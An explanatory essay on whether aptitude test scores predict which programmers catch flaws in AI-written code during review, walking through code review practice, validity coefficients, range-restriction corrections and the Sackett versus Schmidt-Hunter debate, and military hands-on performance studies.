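# Do aptitude tests predict which reviewers catch flaws in AI-written code?

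## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

An aptitude test is a standardized test of reasoning that assumes no knowledge of any particular job. Employers have used such tests in hiring for about a century, and for much of that time psychologists have measured how well the scores predict later job performance. Code review is a more recent practice, in which a second programmer reads each change to a program before it takes effect and either approves it or sends it back. Many software organizations use it. Since 2025, AI systems have written a fast-growing share of the code under review, which makes code review one of the main places where people check an AI system's work.

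Suppose an employer has ten programmers and several AI coding agents (systems that write and run code on their own from a written request). The agents produce more changes each day than the programmers can read carefully. The employer also has each programmer's score on a reasoning test from hiring. Should the employer use these scores to decide who reviews the code? The answer depends on whether programmers with higher scores catch more flaws in AI-written code, how many more they catch, and whether the employer has a better way to choose reviewers.

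### What a code reviewer decides

A change begins when a programmer, or now an AI agent, edits a copy of the existing code. Review software shows the edit as a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old version with the new. On GitHub, the site where much of the world's software is developed, the author submits the diff and a description as a pull request, which is a request to merge the edit into the shared code. GitHub then lets the reviewer comment without taking a position, approve the change as ready to merge, or request changes that the author should make first. A project's administrators can require approval before a merge.

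Google has published an account of its code review process. Nearly every change goes through review, however small. The author uploads the change, deals with any automated comments and sends it to one or more colleagues. They comment and the author revises, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". By default, one such mark is enough. The reviewer who gives it vouches that the code does what its author claims and that another engineer can understand it. Google also wants approval from an owner of that part of the code, who judges whether the change belongs there, and from someone with a qualification in the programming language, who judges style and good practice. In most reviews, one person fills all these roles.

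A reviewer's approval does not guarantee that a change is free of flaws. Google encourages reviewers to accept a change that improves the code, even if it isn't perfect, and treats review as one of several defenses. *Respectful Code Reviews*, a guide for contributors to Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, also says that approval is not a promise that the code will never fail. Google considers keeping the code understandable as it grows a more important benefit of review than finding errors. So the colleague whom everyone calls a good reviewer may be the one who asks useful questions and explains things well, and somebody else may find more bugs.

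Suppose an AI agent adds a 10% discount for returning customers to the function that totals an invoice. The change comes with automated tests, short programs that run the code and compare the result with the expected answer, and they all pass. Each line of the change looks correct when read alone, but a price lookup function in another file already takes off the same 10%, so returning customers will now get 19% off. This is a silent defect, meaning an error in code that passes the checks the reviewer can see. It is also a delocalized defect, meaning one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from several parts of the code.

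### How much of the code AI now writes

According to Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026), AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers approved it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude, and says the 90% or more that its leaders have quoted publicly also includes scripts and experimental code. Both companies sell coding tools, and neither is a typical employer. Still, a reviewer at either firm should now expect AI to have written most of the code in a change.

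In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the code, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

Evidence from a wider set of firms supports this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms brought in AI agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Agents may write worse code, or reviewers may look harder at it; the measures do not include the defects that reviewers missed. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers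 and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution.

AI systems also do some of the reviewing. In the same survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. When a change has already passed automated tests and an AI reviewer, a human reviewer is looking for what both missed. Most of the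 easy errors will be gone, but the double discount may well remain.

### What an aptitude test measures

Here are two items of the kind that such tests contain.

- Which number comes next: 3, 4, 6, 10, 18, …?
- No archived file is encrypted. Some payroll files are encrypted. What follows about payroll files and the archive?

The answer to the first is 34, because the gap between neighboring numbers doubles each time. In the second, it follows that some payroll files are not in the archive. People who do well on number series also tend to do well on deductions, vocabulary questions and puzzles about rotated shapes. General mental ability, which psychologists also call general cognitive ability or *g*, is what performance on different reasoning, verbal, numerical and spatial tests has in common. Here, an aptitude test means a test that measures general mental ability or a broad part of it.

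Employers can also use other kinds of test. A job-knowledge test covers the facts and methods that a particular job requires, which for a reviewer might include the rules of a programming language and the common kinds of security hole. In a work-sample test, the candidate does a piece of the job under standard conditions. For example, the employer with ten programmers could give each of them the same twenty pull requests, some with errors, and see which errors each one finds.

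### What the test is supposed to predict

In psychology, the criterion is the measure of performance that a test is meant to predict. In hiring research, it is often a supervisor's rating. For code reviewers, it could be the share of defects they find, but scoring that requires knowing where the defects are. Researchers therefore often use seeded defects, which are errors they put in the code themselves.

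A fair score for a reviewer needs both the hit rate, which is the share of flawed items the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items the reviewer flags. The hit rate alone is not enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every flaw without distinguishing flawed items from sound ones.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between test scores and the criterion, which is the measure of performance the test is meant to predict. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures go together. At 0, high scorers tend to perform no better or worse than low scorers, and at 1, each person's score would predict their performance exactly. Two features of the data usually lower the coefficient.

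The more familiar problem is an unreliable criterion. Suppose the ten programmers each review twenty changes on Monday and a different twenty on Thursday. If Monday's best reviewers are also the best on Thursday, the measure reflects something lasting about them. If the order shuffles, it mostly reflects luck, such as which bugs were in the batch or who had slept badly. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from stable differences between people rather than from chance, which no test can predict. If test scores correlate .5 with people's true skill at finding defects, but only half of the variation in the measured hit rate is stable, the correlation between test scores and hit rate will be about .35.

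The other is range restriction, which means that test scores vary less among people who have already been selected. The ten programmers got their jobs partly because they reason well, so the weakest scorers are missing from the comparison. If the correlation is .5 among all applicants and the employer hires only from the top half of the scores, it drops to about .33 among the people hired, even though the test and the job are the same.

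Researchers can adjust for both an unreliable criterion and a restricted range. The observed validity is the correlation found in the data. The corrected validity is an estimate of what that correlation would be with a perfectly reliable criterion and, where the correction is justified, the full range of applicants. Corrected figures are larger, sometimes much larger, and they are accurate only if the assumptions behind them hold. Which figure to use also depends on the decision. An employer hiring from a fresh pool of applicants has reason to correct for range restriction, but one choosing among ten current employees does not, because it is comparing only those ten people.

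### How to read a correlation of .2, .3 or .5

Correlations of this size are common in research on tests, but they are hard to picture. The table below puts them in more concrete terms, assuming that test scores and performance both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The last column shows the expected performance of the person with the highest test score in a random group of ten.

| Correlation | Chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on performance | Expected performance of the highest scorer among ten |
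|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50th percentile |
| .2 | 56% | 62nd percentile |
| .3 | 60% | 68th percentile |
| .5 | 67% | 78th percentile |

The percentages in the middle column are also the chance that, of any two programmers, the one with the higher score performs better. Ten programmers make 45 pairs. With a correlation of .3, ranking the programmers by score puts about 27 of those pairs in the right order, compared with about 22 or 23 by tossing a coin.

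A correlation of .3 between test scores and performance is of very little use for judging one person, because two out of five people in the top half on the test are in the bottom half on performance. It is still useful to an employer who makes many such choices and has no other information, since picking a 68th-percentile reviewer costs no more than picking an average one. A work sample of twenty changes might predict performance better, and the test scores would then matter only for what they added to it.

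### Three claims that need separate evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that aptitude tests predict job performance, that they predict who catches defects, and that choosing reviewers by test score would make oversight adequate. Either of the first two could be true while the next is false.

The claim that aptitude tests predict job performance has by far the most research behind it, though psychologists still dispute how large the correlation is. Job performance here means overall performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. A programmer can earn a high rating by writing code quickly, meeting deadlines and helping colleagues, yet be bad at finding other people's mistakes.

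It is less clear whether tests predict defect detection. We might expect them to, because to notice the double discount, a reviewer has to hold several facts in mind and work out what they jointly imply, and the item about payroll files calls for something similar. But a test-taker knows there is a problem to solve and has everything needed to solve it on the page, while the reviewer of the invoice change does not know whether anything is wrong and has to think of opening another file. Knowing that system well, or being suspicious, might matter more than reasoning ability. No study seems to have given the same people both a validated aptitude test and AI-written code with known defects. The evidence therefore has to come from research that relates cognitive tests to work on human-written code, and from experiments in which people check AI-written code without having taken such a test.

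The claim about adequate oversight goes furthest. Human oversight means people checking an AI system's work with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Its adequacy depends on how many defects get through, whereas a correlation describes how people rank against each other. If the best of the ten programmers caught three flawed changes in ten and the worst caught one, a test that ranked them perfectly would have a validity coefficient close to 1. An employer who used it to pick the best reviewer would still merge seven of every ten flawed changes. If all ten programmers caught nearly everything, the scores would be useless for choosing among them, but the oversight would be adequate.

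## How well do aptitude tests predict job performance?

For more than twenty years, the standard estimate of the correlation between aptitude test scores and job performance was .51, from a 1998 review of hiring methods by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Paul Sackett and colleagues, lowered the estimate to .31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, put the correlation at .22 in studies from this century.

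All three figures come from meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The highest scorer among ten people would be expected to perform at the 78th percentile if the figure is .51, but only at the 63rd if it is .22.

| Estimate | Studies behind it | Observed | Corrected for unreliable ratings | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Medium-complexity jobs in a US government testing program | .28 | .36 | .51 |
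| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 884 studies of 88,894 people, mostly from the same program | .24 | .31 | no correction |
| *A Contemporary Look*, 2023 | 153 samples with 40,740 people, from this century | .16 | about .21 | .22 |

Most of the drop from .51 to .31 occurs because Schmidt and Hunter corrected for range restriction and Sackett and colleagues did not. The drop from .31 to .22 comes from a lower observed correlation.

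### The two corrections

Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and researchers take the correlation between their ratings as the reliability of the criterion. To correct for unreliability, they divide the observed correlation *r* by the square root of that reliability:

corrected correlation = *r* / √(reliability)

Meta-analysts without better information usually assume a reliability of .52 or .60. Dividing an observed correlation of .16 by the square root of .60 (.775) gives about .21, and using .52 instead gives .22. Sackett and colleagues mostly use .60, the more cautious choice, and calculate that .52 would raise their estimate for aptitude tests only from .31 to .33.

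This correction treats whatever two supervisors agree on as performance and everything else as error. According to the commentary *Do selection tests really work better than we think they do*, Foster and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that researchers should count only the part of a rating that reflects the person rated. Common selection tests would then explain more of the differences in performance than even the most optimistic earlier estimates suggested. But supervisors can also both like someone or share a wrong impression of them, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they are measuring good work.

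The correction for range restriction is more complicated:

*R* = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants. *U* is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the applicants' test scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of the people hired. If *U* is 1.5, a correlation of .25 becomes .375 / 1.038, or about .36. If *U* is 1, *R* equals *r*.

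The formula assumes that each extra point on the test goes with the same average gain in performance at every score level, and that the employer selected people directly on their test scores. If the employer selected people some other way, a different formula applies, which gives a larger correction for the same *U*. Researchers who also correct for unreliability do so first, because the reliability figure usually comes from ratings of people who already have the job.

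So the size of the range correction depends on *U*. Knowing *U* requires the test scores of all the applicants, including those the employer rejected, and few studies have those scores.

### Where the .51 came from

The General Aptitude Test Battery is a set of tests that US government employment offices used to guide job seekers and refer them to employers. Over several decades, the US Employment Service ran more than 700 studies of how well the scores predicted performance in particular jobs. In most of these studies, people who already held the job took the tests, and their supervisors rated their performance. In 1983, Hunter analyzed 515 of the studies and sorted the jobs into five levels of complexity. Schmidt and Hunter's .51 is the result for the middle level.

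At that level, the average observed correlation was .28. Hunter assumed a reliability of .60 for the ratings, which raised the correlation to .36, and a *U* of 1.5, which raised it to .51. (The formula gives .50 with these rounded figures.) The range correction therefore added .15, about twice as much as the correction for unreliable ratings.

Hunter had no data on applicants, so he instead pooled the workers from all the jobs in the database. He found that the standard deviation of scores within a job was about .67 of the standard deviation in the whole pool, which gives the *U* of 1.5. In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences questioned this substitution. The pool represented the national workforce, but an employer needs to know how much scores vary among applicants for one particular job, who probably resemble each other more than workers in general do. Sackett and Ostgaard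 later found that the standard deviation among applicants for a job was on average 10% smaller than in the workforce.

### Why Sackett and colleagues dropped the range correction

Their main objection concerns how the people in these studies got their jobs. Suppose an employer hires programmers by interview, and a few years later a psychologist gives them a reasoning test and compares their scores with their supervisors' ratings. The test played no part in hiring, so its scores will vary less among the programmers than among the original applicants only to the extent that people who interview well also do well on the test. Psychologists call this reduced variation indirect range restriction, and they call a study of current employees a concurrent study.

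Sackett and colleagues calculate how much hiring can narrow the spread of test scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired is .60 of its value among all applicants. The highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between an aptitude test and any other common selection method is about .50. Hiring the top half by a method with that correlation reduces the standard deviation only to .92, and hiring the top tenth only to .89, for a *U* of about 1.12. Random error in the test scores weakens the effect further. If the test has a reliability of .80, employers would have to hire the top tenth of applicants by a method that correlates .9 with the test to produce Hunter's .67.

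In the government program, employers had not used the test scores to select anyone. About 80% of the studies tested current employees. In the others, employment offices tested applicants but did not give employers the results. A later set of 264 studies, which followed similar procedures, had a *U* of only 1.06.

The same problem affects a large European meta-analysis from 2003, by Salgado and colleagues, which reported an observed correlation of .29 and a fully corrected one of .62. The researchers calculated a *U* of 1.61 from a minority of the studies and then applied the correction to all of them, although 78% were studies of current employees. About half of the studies behind that *U* did not report how much scores varied among applicants. For these, the researchers estimated *U* from the share of applicants hired, as if the test had been the only basis for hiring. Such estimates can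 be far off. In one study of American colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average, *U* would have been 1.54 if the colleges had looked only at scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, but it was actually 1.2.

Sackett and colleagues combined the earlier and later American studies with the European ones and a smaller British set. They corrected only for unreliable ratings and estimated the correlation at .31. They accept that some range restriction probably remains, but they leave out any correction that they cannot base on good information. SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, gives the same advice: "when in doubt, don't correct". With a rating reliability of .52 and the most indirect range restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible, the estimate would be .36.

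Some practitioners welcomed the lower figures. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the Design of Selection Systems* that some of them had failed to find validities as high as the old ones in their own organizations and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

### The case for a larger correction

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) object in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that Sackett and colleagues reasoned about how much restriction there should be when they could have looked at the data. The test battery's manual reports the standard deviation of scores in each sample, and Hunter used those figures. If scores vary much less within a job than in the workforce, something has narrowed their range, and Ones and Viswesvaran think the cause does not matter. Employers may have moved people into jobs that suit them, promoted the best and dismissed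 the worst. Some may have been checking a test they already used for hiring.

*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) adds that employers select for reasoning ability even when they give no test. They ask for degrees, which partly reflect ability, and hold interviews, where people who reason well tend to do better. People also move toward jobs that match their ability. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) identifies conditions under which range restriction among current employees can be large.

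Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's use of the whole workforce. Employment offices gave the battery to unemployed people looking for many kinds of work, so the applicant pool resembled the national workforce. Cucina and Hayes also cite older research in which studies of applicants and studies of current employees produced nearly the same observed correlations, .23 and .21, which suggests that range restriction is about the same in both kinds of study.

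Replying to Oh and colleagues, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, agree that some settings produce substantial restriction but consider them uncommon. They describe such a setting as one where the employer's hiring method correlates above .70 with the test and the employer hires no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study in these meta-analyses was like that. Sackett and colleagues had argued in 2022 that promotions and dismissals have only a small effect on the correlation because they depend on many things besides rated performance, such as attendance or signs of leadership.

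Sackett and colleagues seem to have the better argument about employers in general. The similar correlations of .23 and .21 are weak evidence against them, since both kinds of study could have a little restriction as easily as a lot. The standard deviations in the manual are harder to dismiss, and nobody seems to have a good explanation for them. Kulikowski's explanation is that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, but Cucina and Hayes doubt this because people are poor judges of their own ability. If Kulikowski is right, much of the sorting presumably happens before anyone applies, so the applicants for a job are also more alike in ability than the workforce as a whole. Hunter's correction would then still be too large for an employer who hires from those applicants.

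Ones and Viswesvaran suggest correcting for range restriction with the workforce's standard deviation reduced by 10%, to allow for the narrower range among applicants. They consider the result more accurate than no correction. Hunter's *U* would then fall from 1.5 to 1.35, and the corrected validity for medium-complexity jobs would be about .46. This may be the strongest case for a high estimate, though it rests on studies more than forty years old.

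Kulikowski also considers it unfair to compare .51, which is for jobs of medium complexity, with .31, which is for jobs of all kinds. Tests do predict performance better in more complex jobs, but this explains little of the gap. In the older government studies, the correlation after correction for unreliable ratings is .36 for medium-complexity jobs and .32 for all jobs. Sackett and colleagues also point out that the meta-analyses of other hiring methods mix jobs of all levels, so the figure for aptitude tests should too if the aim is to compare the methods.

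The dispute has not ended. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by six of the critics, defends the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. On the other side, Schoen welcomes the lower figures in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* but calls any use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice".

### Why the correlation is lower in recent studies

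Even if the critics are entirely right about range restriction, that would not explain why the observed correlation is .24 in the older data and .16 in the newer. *A Contemporary Look* corrects for unreliable ratings in all studies, but for range restriction only in studies of applicants. If the reliability of the ratings is .60, the first correction alone raises .16 to .21, so the range correction adds very little.

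In a comment on an earlier conference version of this work, Ones and Viswesvaran question whether its studies are typical. By 2000, most specialists already accepted that aptitude tests predict performance. They suggest that researchers may therefore have been more likely to publish results that contradicted this, or studies showing that a new method adds to what the tests can do. Either would lower the average, but Ones and Viswesvaran do not show that this happened.

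Another explanation, suggested in the conference version, is that manufacturing has become less important and teamwork more so. Supervisors who once rated how much a worker produced, and how well, may now also consider whether the worker helps colleagues, which depends less on reasoning ability. Cucina and Hayes find this hard to reconcile with the growth of knowledge work. If jobs are becoming more complex, and tests predict performance better in complex jobs, validity should be rising.

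*A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability validity* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) offers an explanation that fits both observations. Steel and Fariborzi compared scores from four periods on the Wonderlic, a widely used aptitude test, and found that the scores of applicants for the same occupation have become more alike. They attribute this to rising education. Employers who require a degree are using it as a rough substitute for an aptitude test, so many people who would score low never apply.

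Steel and Fariborzi then analyzed 649 validity coefficients from the Wonderlic and the government battery and found that both observed and corrected correlations had fallen sharply. At the extremes, test scores accounted for 42.3% of the variation in performance in the historical corrected figures (a correlation of about .65) and 2.6% in the contemporary ones (about .16). They also found that the range correction now makes little difference in about 75% of cases.

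If they are right, a test of reasoning ability now predicts job performance less well because applicants differ less in that ability, though the ability itself may matter as much as ever. A high estimate for the past workforce and a low one for today's applicants could then both be correct. The same reasoning should apply to programmers if most of them have degrees.

### How aptitude tests compare with other methods

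In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter ranked aptitude tests close to the top among methods of predicting job performance, level with structured interviews and just behind work samples. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions about the job and scores the answers against a fixed standard. The 2022 ranking has a different order and lower values for most methods.

| Method | Estimate in 1998 | Estimate in 2022 | Middle 80% of settings |
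|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 to .66 |
| Job-knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 to .57 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 to .45 |
| Aptitude test | .51 | .31 | .13 to .49 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 to .39 |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 to .21 |

The last column shows how much validity varies from one setting to another, excluding the variation expected by chance. One setting in ten falls below the lower number and one in ten above the higher. Structured interviews have the highest average, but an employer whose interviews are in the worst tenth would do better with an average aptitude test. One likely reason for the wide spread is that employers write their own questions, some better than others.

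Based on the 2022 figures, an employer could reasonably expect an aptitude test's correlation with job performance to be anywhere from .13 to .49. The newer average of .22 has a standard deviation of .11 across settings, so 80% of settings should fall between about .08 and .36. At .08, the test is almost useless for choosing people. An employer who wants to avoid a bad outcome might therefore prefer a method with a higher lower limit, even if its average is no better. In the 2022 figures, work samples beat aptitude tests by only .02 on average, but by .08 at the lower limit.

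Small differences in the ranking deserve little weight, because each method's average comes from different studies, in which supervisors may have been rating different things. Sackett and colleagues give the example of assessment centers, where trained observers score candidates on simulated work exercises. In separate meta-analyses, aptitude tests had a higher validity (.51) than assessment centers (.37). But in studies where the same people did both and researchers used the same measure of performance, assessment centers had a validity of .44 and aptitude tests .22.

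Sackett and colleagues note that using the newer estimate for aptitude tests, which was .23 in the conference version, would move the tests from fifth place to twelfth. But the values for the other methods still come largely from older studies, and some of them might also fall if researchers used only studies from this century.

Cost also matters. Kulikowski points out that a manager can buy an aptitude test ready-made, whereas a good structured interview takes time, money and skill to develop for each job. Job-knowledge tests and work samples make sense only for people who already have some training, but an employer choosing code reviewers from its own programmers can use them. If the employer already has those programmers' aptitude scores, using them adds no cost.

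### What an aptitude test adds to a work sample

An employer can also combine methods, and then the question is how much the aptitude test adds. For two predictors with validities *a* and *b* that correlate *c* with each other, the best weighted combination has a validity of

√((*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²))

Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of .38 between work samples and aptitude scores. At that correlation, combining a work sample that has a validity of .33 with an aptitude test that has a validity of .31 would give a combined validity of about .39. If the aptitude test's validity were only .22, the combined validity would be about .35.

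Sackett and colleagues made a similar comparison with six methods, including structured interviews, personality measures and aptitude tests. Leaving out the aptitude test lowered the combined validity from .66 to .46 under the old estimates, but only from .61 to .56 under the new ones. Some employers may accept that loss, because the average scores of Black and white candidates differ more on aptitude tests than on the other methods.

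Cucina and Hayes reply that an employer who drops the aptitude test may still be testing aptitude through the alternatives. In the studies they pooled, scores on job-knowledge tests correlated .50 with general mental ability, presumably in part because people who reason well learn the job faster. This overlap is also a reason for an employer who already uses a job-knowledge test to expect less from adding an aptitude test.

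### Which estimate to use

The argument about range restriction hardly matters for the employer with ten programmers, because most of the studies measured the correlation among current employees. After correction for unreliable ratings alone, the average correlation is about .21 in this century's studies and .31 in the older ones. A range of .2 to .3 is therefore defensible for a typical job, and the more recent evidence supports the lower end.

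Programming is more complex than the typical job, which is a reason to lean toward the upper end. In the old government studies, Ones and Viswesvaran report an average observed correlation of .32 for professional and managerial jobs, compared with .13 for unskilled ones. Correcting for a reliability of .60 raises the .32 to .41. But that average comes from only 36 studies, all decades old, and if Steel and Fariborzi are right about degrees, validity should have fallen most in jobs that require one. A value near .4 for programmers is possible, but an employer should not count on it.

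For an employer hiring from a new pool of applicants for a typical job, the estimates that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible range from .22 to .36. The compromise that Ones and Viswesvaran suggest would raise the top of that range to about .46. The old figure of .51 no longer works as a general estimate. At best, it describes how well the test would have predicted performance in medium-complexity jobs decades ago if employers had drawn applicants from the entire workforce.

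## Does the answer change when performance is measured by the work itself?

Nearly all the studies in the previous section compared test scores with supervisors' ratings, whereas a code reviewer's hit rate is measured from the work itself. When researchers have scored people's work directly, aptitude tests have usually predicted those scores about as well as they predict ratings, and in some military studies better. How well they predict depends heavily on the kind of work and on whether people knew they were taking a test.

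### What supervisors' ratings measure

A supervisor can easily see that a programmer answers review requests within the hour, writes helpful comments and stays late before a release, but has a much harder time seeing which flaws the programmer missed. If a reviewer approves the double discount, no one may notice the lost revenue for months, and even then the supervisor may well blame the author of the change.

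The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), an evaluation of a large military research project, shows how far ratings can differ from skill at the task. In nine Army jobs, ratings of soldiers' job skills correlated only .18 to .28 with their scores on hands-on tests of those jobs. Written tests of job knowledge correlated more strongly with the hands-on scores, at .35 to .57. Random error explains only part of the gap between ratings and hands-on scores. Assuming reliabilities of .60 for the ratings and .72 for the hands-on tests, correcting for this error would raise the highest rating correlation from .28 to about .43.

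According to the National Research Council, raters tend to give one overall impression however detailed the form is, and they favor people they like. But ratings can also reflect effort, leadership and self-discipline, which employers have good reason to value and hands-on tests do not measure.

Psychologists also distinguish between maximum performance, which is what people achieve over a short period when they know they are being tested and try hard, and typical performance, which is what they do from day to day. If the employer gives each programmer twenty changes to review on a Monday morning and announces that it will count the errors they find, it measures something close to the maximum. How they review their fortieth pull request on a Friday afternoon is typical performance. An aptitude test also measures people at their best, so it may predict the Monday result better than the Friday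 one.

### Five measures of performance from one testing program

Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, collected 467 technical reports from the US government program behind the old .51 estimate. The reports cover 630 samples of workers and trainees from 1950 to 1985. The paper calculates the validity of the aptitude test separately for each measure of performance. The table gives the results for jobs of medium complexity.

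| Measure of performance | Samples | People | Observed | Corrected for unreliability | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-sample test | 9 | 562 | .31 | .34 | .55 |
| Supervisor's rating | 214 | 17,977 | .27 | .32 | .44 |
| Production records | 7 | 357 | .21 | .24 | .37 |
| Instructor's rating in training | 35 | 3,336 | .34 | .40 | .53 |
| Grades in training | 33 | 2,235 | .39 | .43 | .64 |

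The last column contains the estimates Salgado and Moscoso prefer. They conclude that aptitude tests predict work samples better than ratings, and suggest that the tests may predict maximum performance better than typical performance. But the column before it, which uses their reliability figures without correcting for range restriction, shows almost no difference between the two (.34 and .32). Most of the apparent advantage of work samples therefore comes from the range correction, for which Salgado and Moscoso estimated the spread of applicants' scores by Hunter's disputed method. The result for work samples also comes from only nine samples. None had a reliability figure for the work-sample scores, so Salgado and Moscoso used .84, from other research.

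Production records are also an objective measure, but they have the lowest correlation in the table, so objective scoring doesn't guarantee higher validity. In simple jobs, the observed correlation is only .12 across 24 samples. Production records count what people produce over ordinary working weeks, so they measure typical performance. A test with seeded defects resembles a work sample, but the number of defects a reviewer catches over a year of ordinary work may be more like a production record.

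Salgado and Moscoso found no studies that used work samples or production records in highly complex jobs, which probably include programming. The observed correlation with ratings was .28 in highly complex jobs, almost the same as the .27 in medium-complexity jobs.

### Hands-on tests in the military

The best evidence on performance at the task itself comes from a US military research project prompted by a scoring mistake. Between 1976 and 1980, the military used a faulty formula to score its entrance test, and about 250,000 people enlisted who would normally have failed to qualify. Congress wanted to know how this was affecting job performance. According to the National Research Council, officials found that they had mostly assumed test scores were linked to performance and had little evidence for it. In 1980, the Department of Defense began the project to measure performance directly,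 and more than 15,000 troops eventually took part.

For each job, the researchers chose about 15 tasks for hands-on testing from a list of 300 to 400. They broke each task into steps, and an examiner watched the person work and scored the result. The researchers defined performance as how well people can do the job, and deliberately left out how well they do it from day to day. The hands-on scores therefore measure maximum performance.

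The aptitude measure was the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which combines mathematical and verbal items. Across 23 jobs, the National Research Council reports a median observed correlation of .26 between this test and the hands-on scores. Correcting for range restriction raises the median to .38. This correction is better justified here than in the civilian studies because the military had used the test itself to decide who could enlist. The hands-on test for one Navy job had a reliability of .72. If the other hands-on tests were similarly reliable, correcting for unreliability alone would raise the median from .26 to about .31.

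One earlier study allows a more direct comparison because it scored soldiers in the same four jobs on both work samples and supervisors' ratings. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes its results for 1,474 soldiers. Over the first five years in the job, aptitude scores correlated .38 to .42 with work samples and .18 to .36 with ratings. This is better evidence that aptitude tests predict task performance more accurately than they predict ratings, at least when the task is a test of what people can do.

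The observed correlations varied widely between jobs around the median of .26, from .10 for jet engine mechanics and air traffic controllers to .49 for Marine machinegunners. They also varied between tasks within a job. For Marine riflemen, scores on a related aptitude measure correlated .51 with finding their way across country, .13 with shooting a rifle and .02 with throwing hand grenades. This is partly because the navigation test was much more reliable than the grenade test, but navigation also takes more reasoning. The overall validity for riflemen therefore depended on how much weight the Marines gave each task.

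Code review is more like navigation than throwing grenades, which is a reason to expect a correlation above the median. But finding faults is also part of a mechanic's work, and the correlation was only .10 for jet engine mechanics and .13 for the Army's vehicle mechanics. The hands-on tests may have contained more routine repairs than hard diagnoses, so these results are only weak evidence about finding defects.

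### Does experience make the test less useful?

Perhaps reasoning ability helps people only while they are learning the job. If so, an aptitude test would be useful for choosing among new graduates but not among programmers who have worked on the same code for years.

The military data provide a large test of this idea. Hambrick and colleagues obtained results for 10,088 people in 31 jobs and grouped these people by time in service.

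| Time in service | People | Correlation between aptitude and hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 747 | .34 |
| Second year | 5,234 | .21 |
| Third year | 2,338 | .19 |
| More than three years | 1,769 | .22 |

The average correlation, weighted by the number of people, is about .22. It drops from .34 to .21 after the first year and then stays roughly level. Hambrick and colleagues analyzed all 10,088 people together and found that aptitude predicted performance slightly less well as experience increased, but the effect accounted for only 0.05% of the variation in performance. Their later journal article on the same data, *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (2024), combines separate results for each job and reports "no evidence for diminishing validity". That seems right for the years after the first, but the initial drop is too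 large to put down to chance.

Most of these people were still early in their careers. Hambrick and colleagues cite an analysis of the civilian government program in which test scores still correlated .20 with supervisors' ratings among workers with more than ten years in the job. Experience also did not close the gap between high and low scorers. According to the National Research Council, the lowest-scoring group performed slightly worse after more than three years than the highest-scoring group did in its first year.

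But time in a job is a poor measure of knowledge, and knowledge may have more effect than time on how well ability predicts performance. In one study that Hambrick and colleagues describe, 67 people mapped the rock structure of an area from what they could see on the ground. Spatial ability helped only those who knew less geology. In another, people judged the risk of a knee injury. Their knowledge of such injuries correlated .59 with performance, while scores on two cognitive tests had no significant effect. Other studies, for example of pilots, found that ability helped experts and novices about equally. Of the 15 studies that Hambrick and colleagues compared, three showed ability mattering less among people with more expertise, ten did not, and two were unclear or mixed. Most were too small to settle the question.

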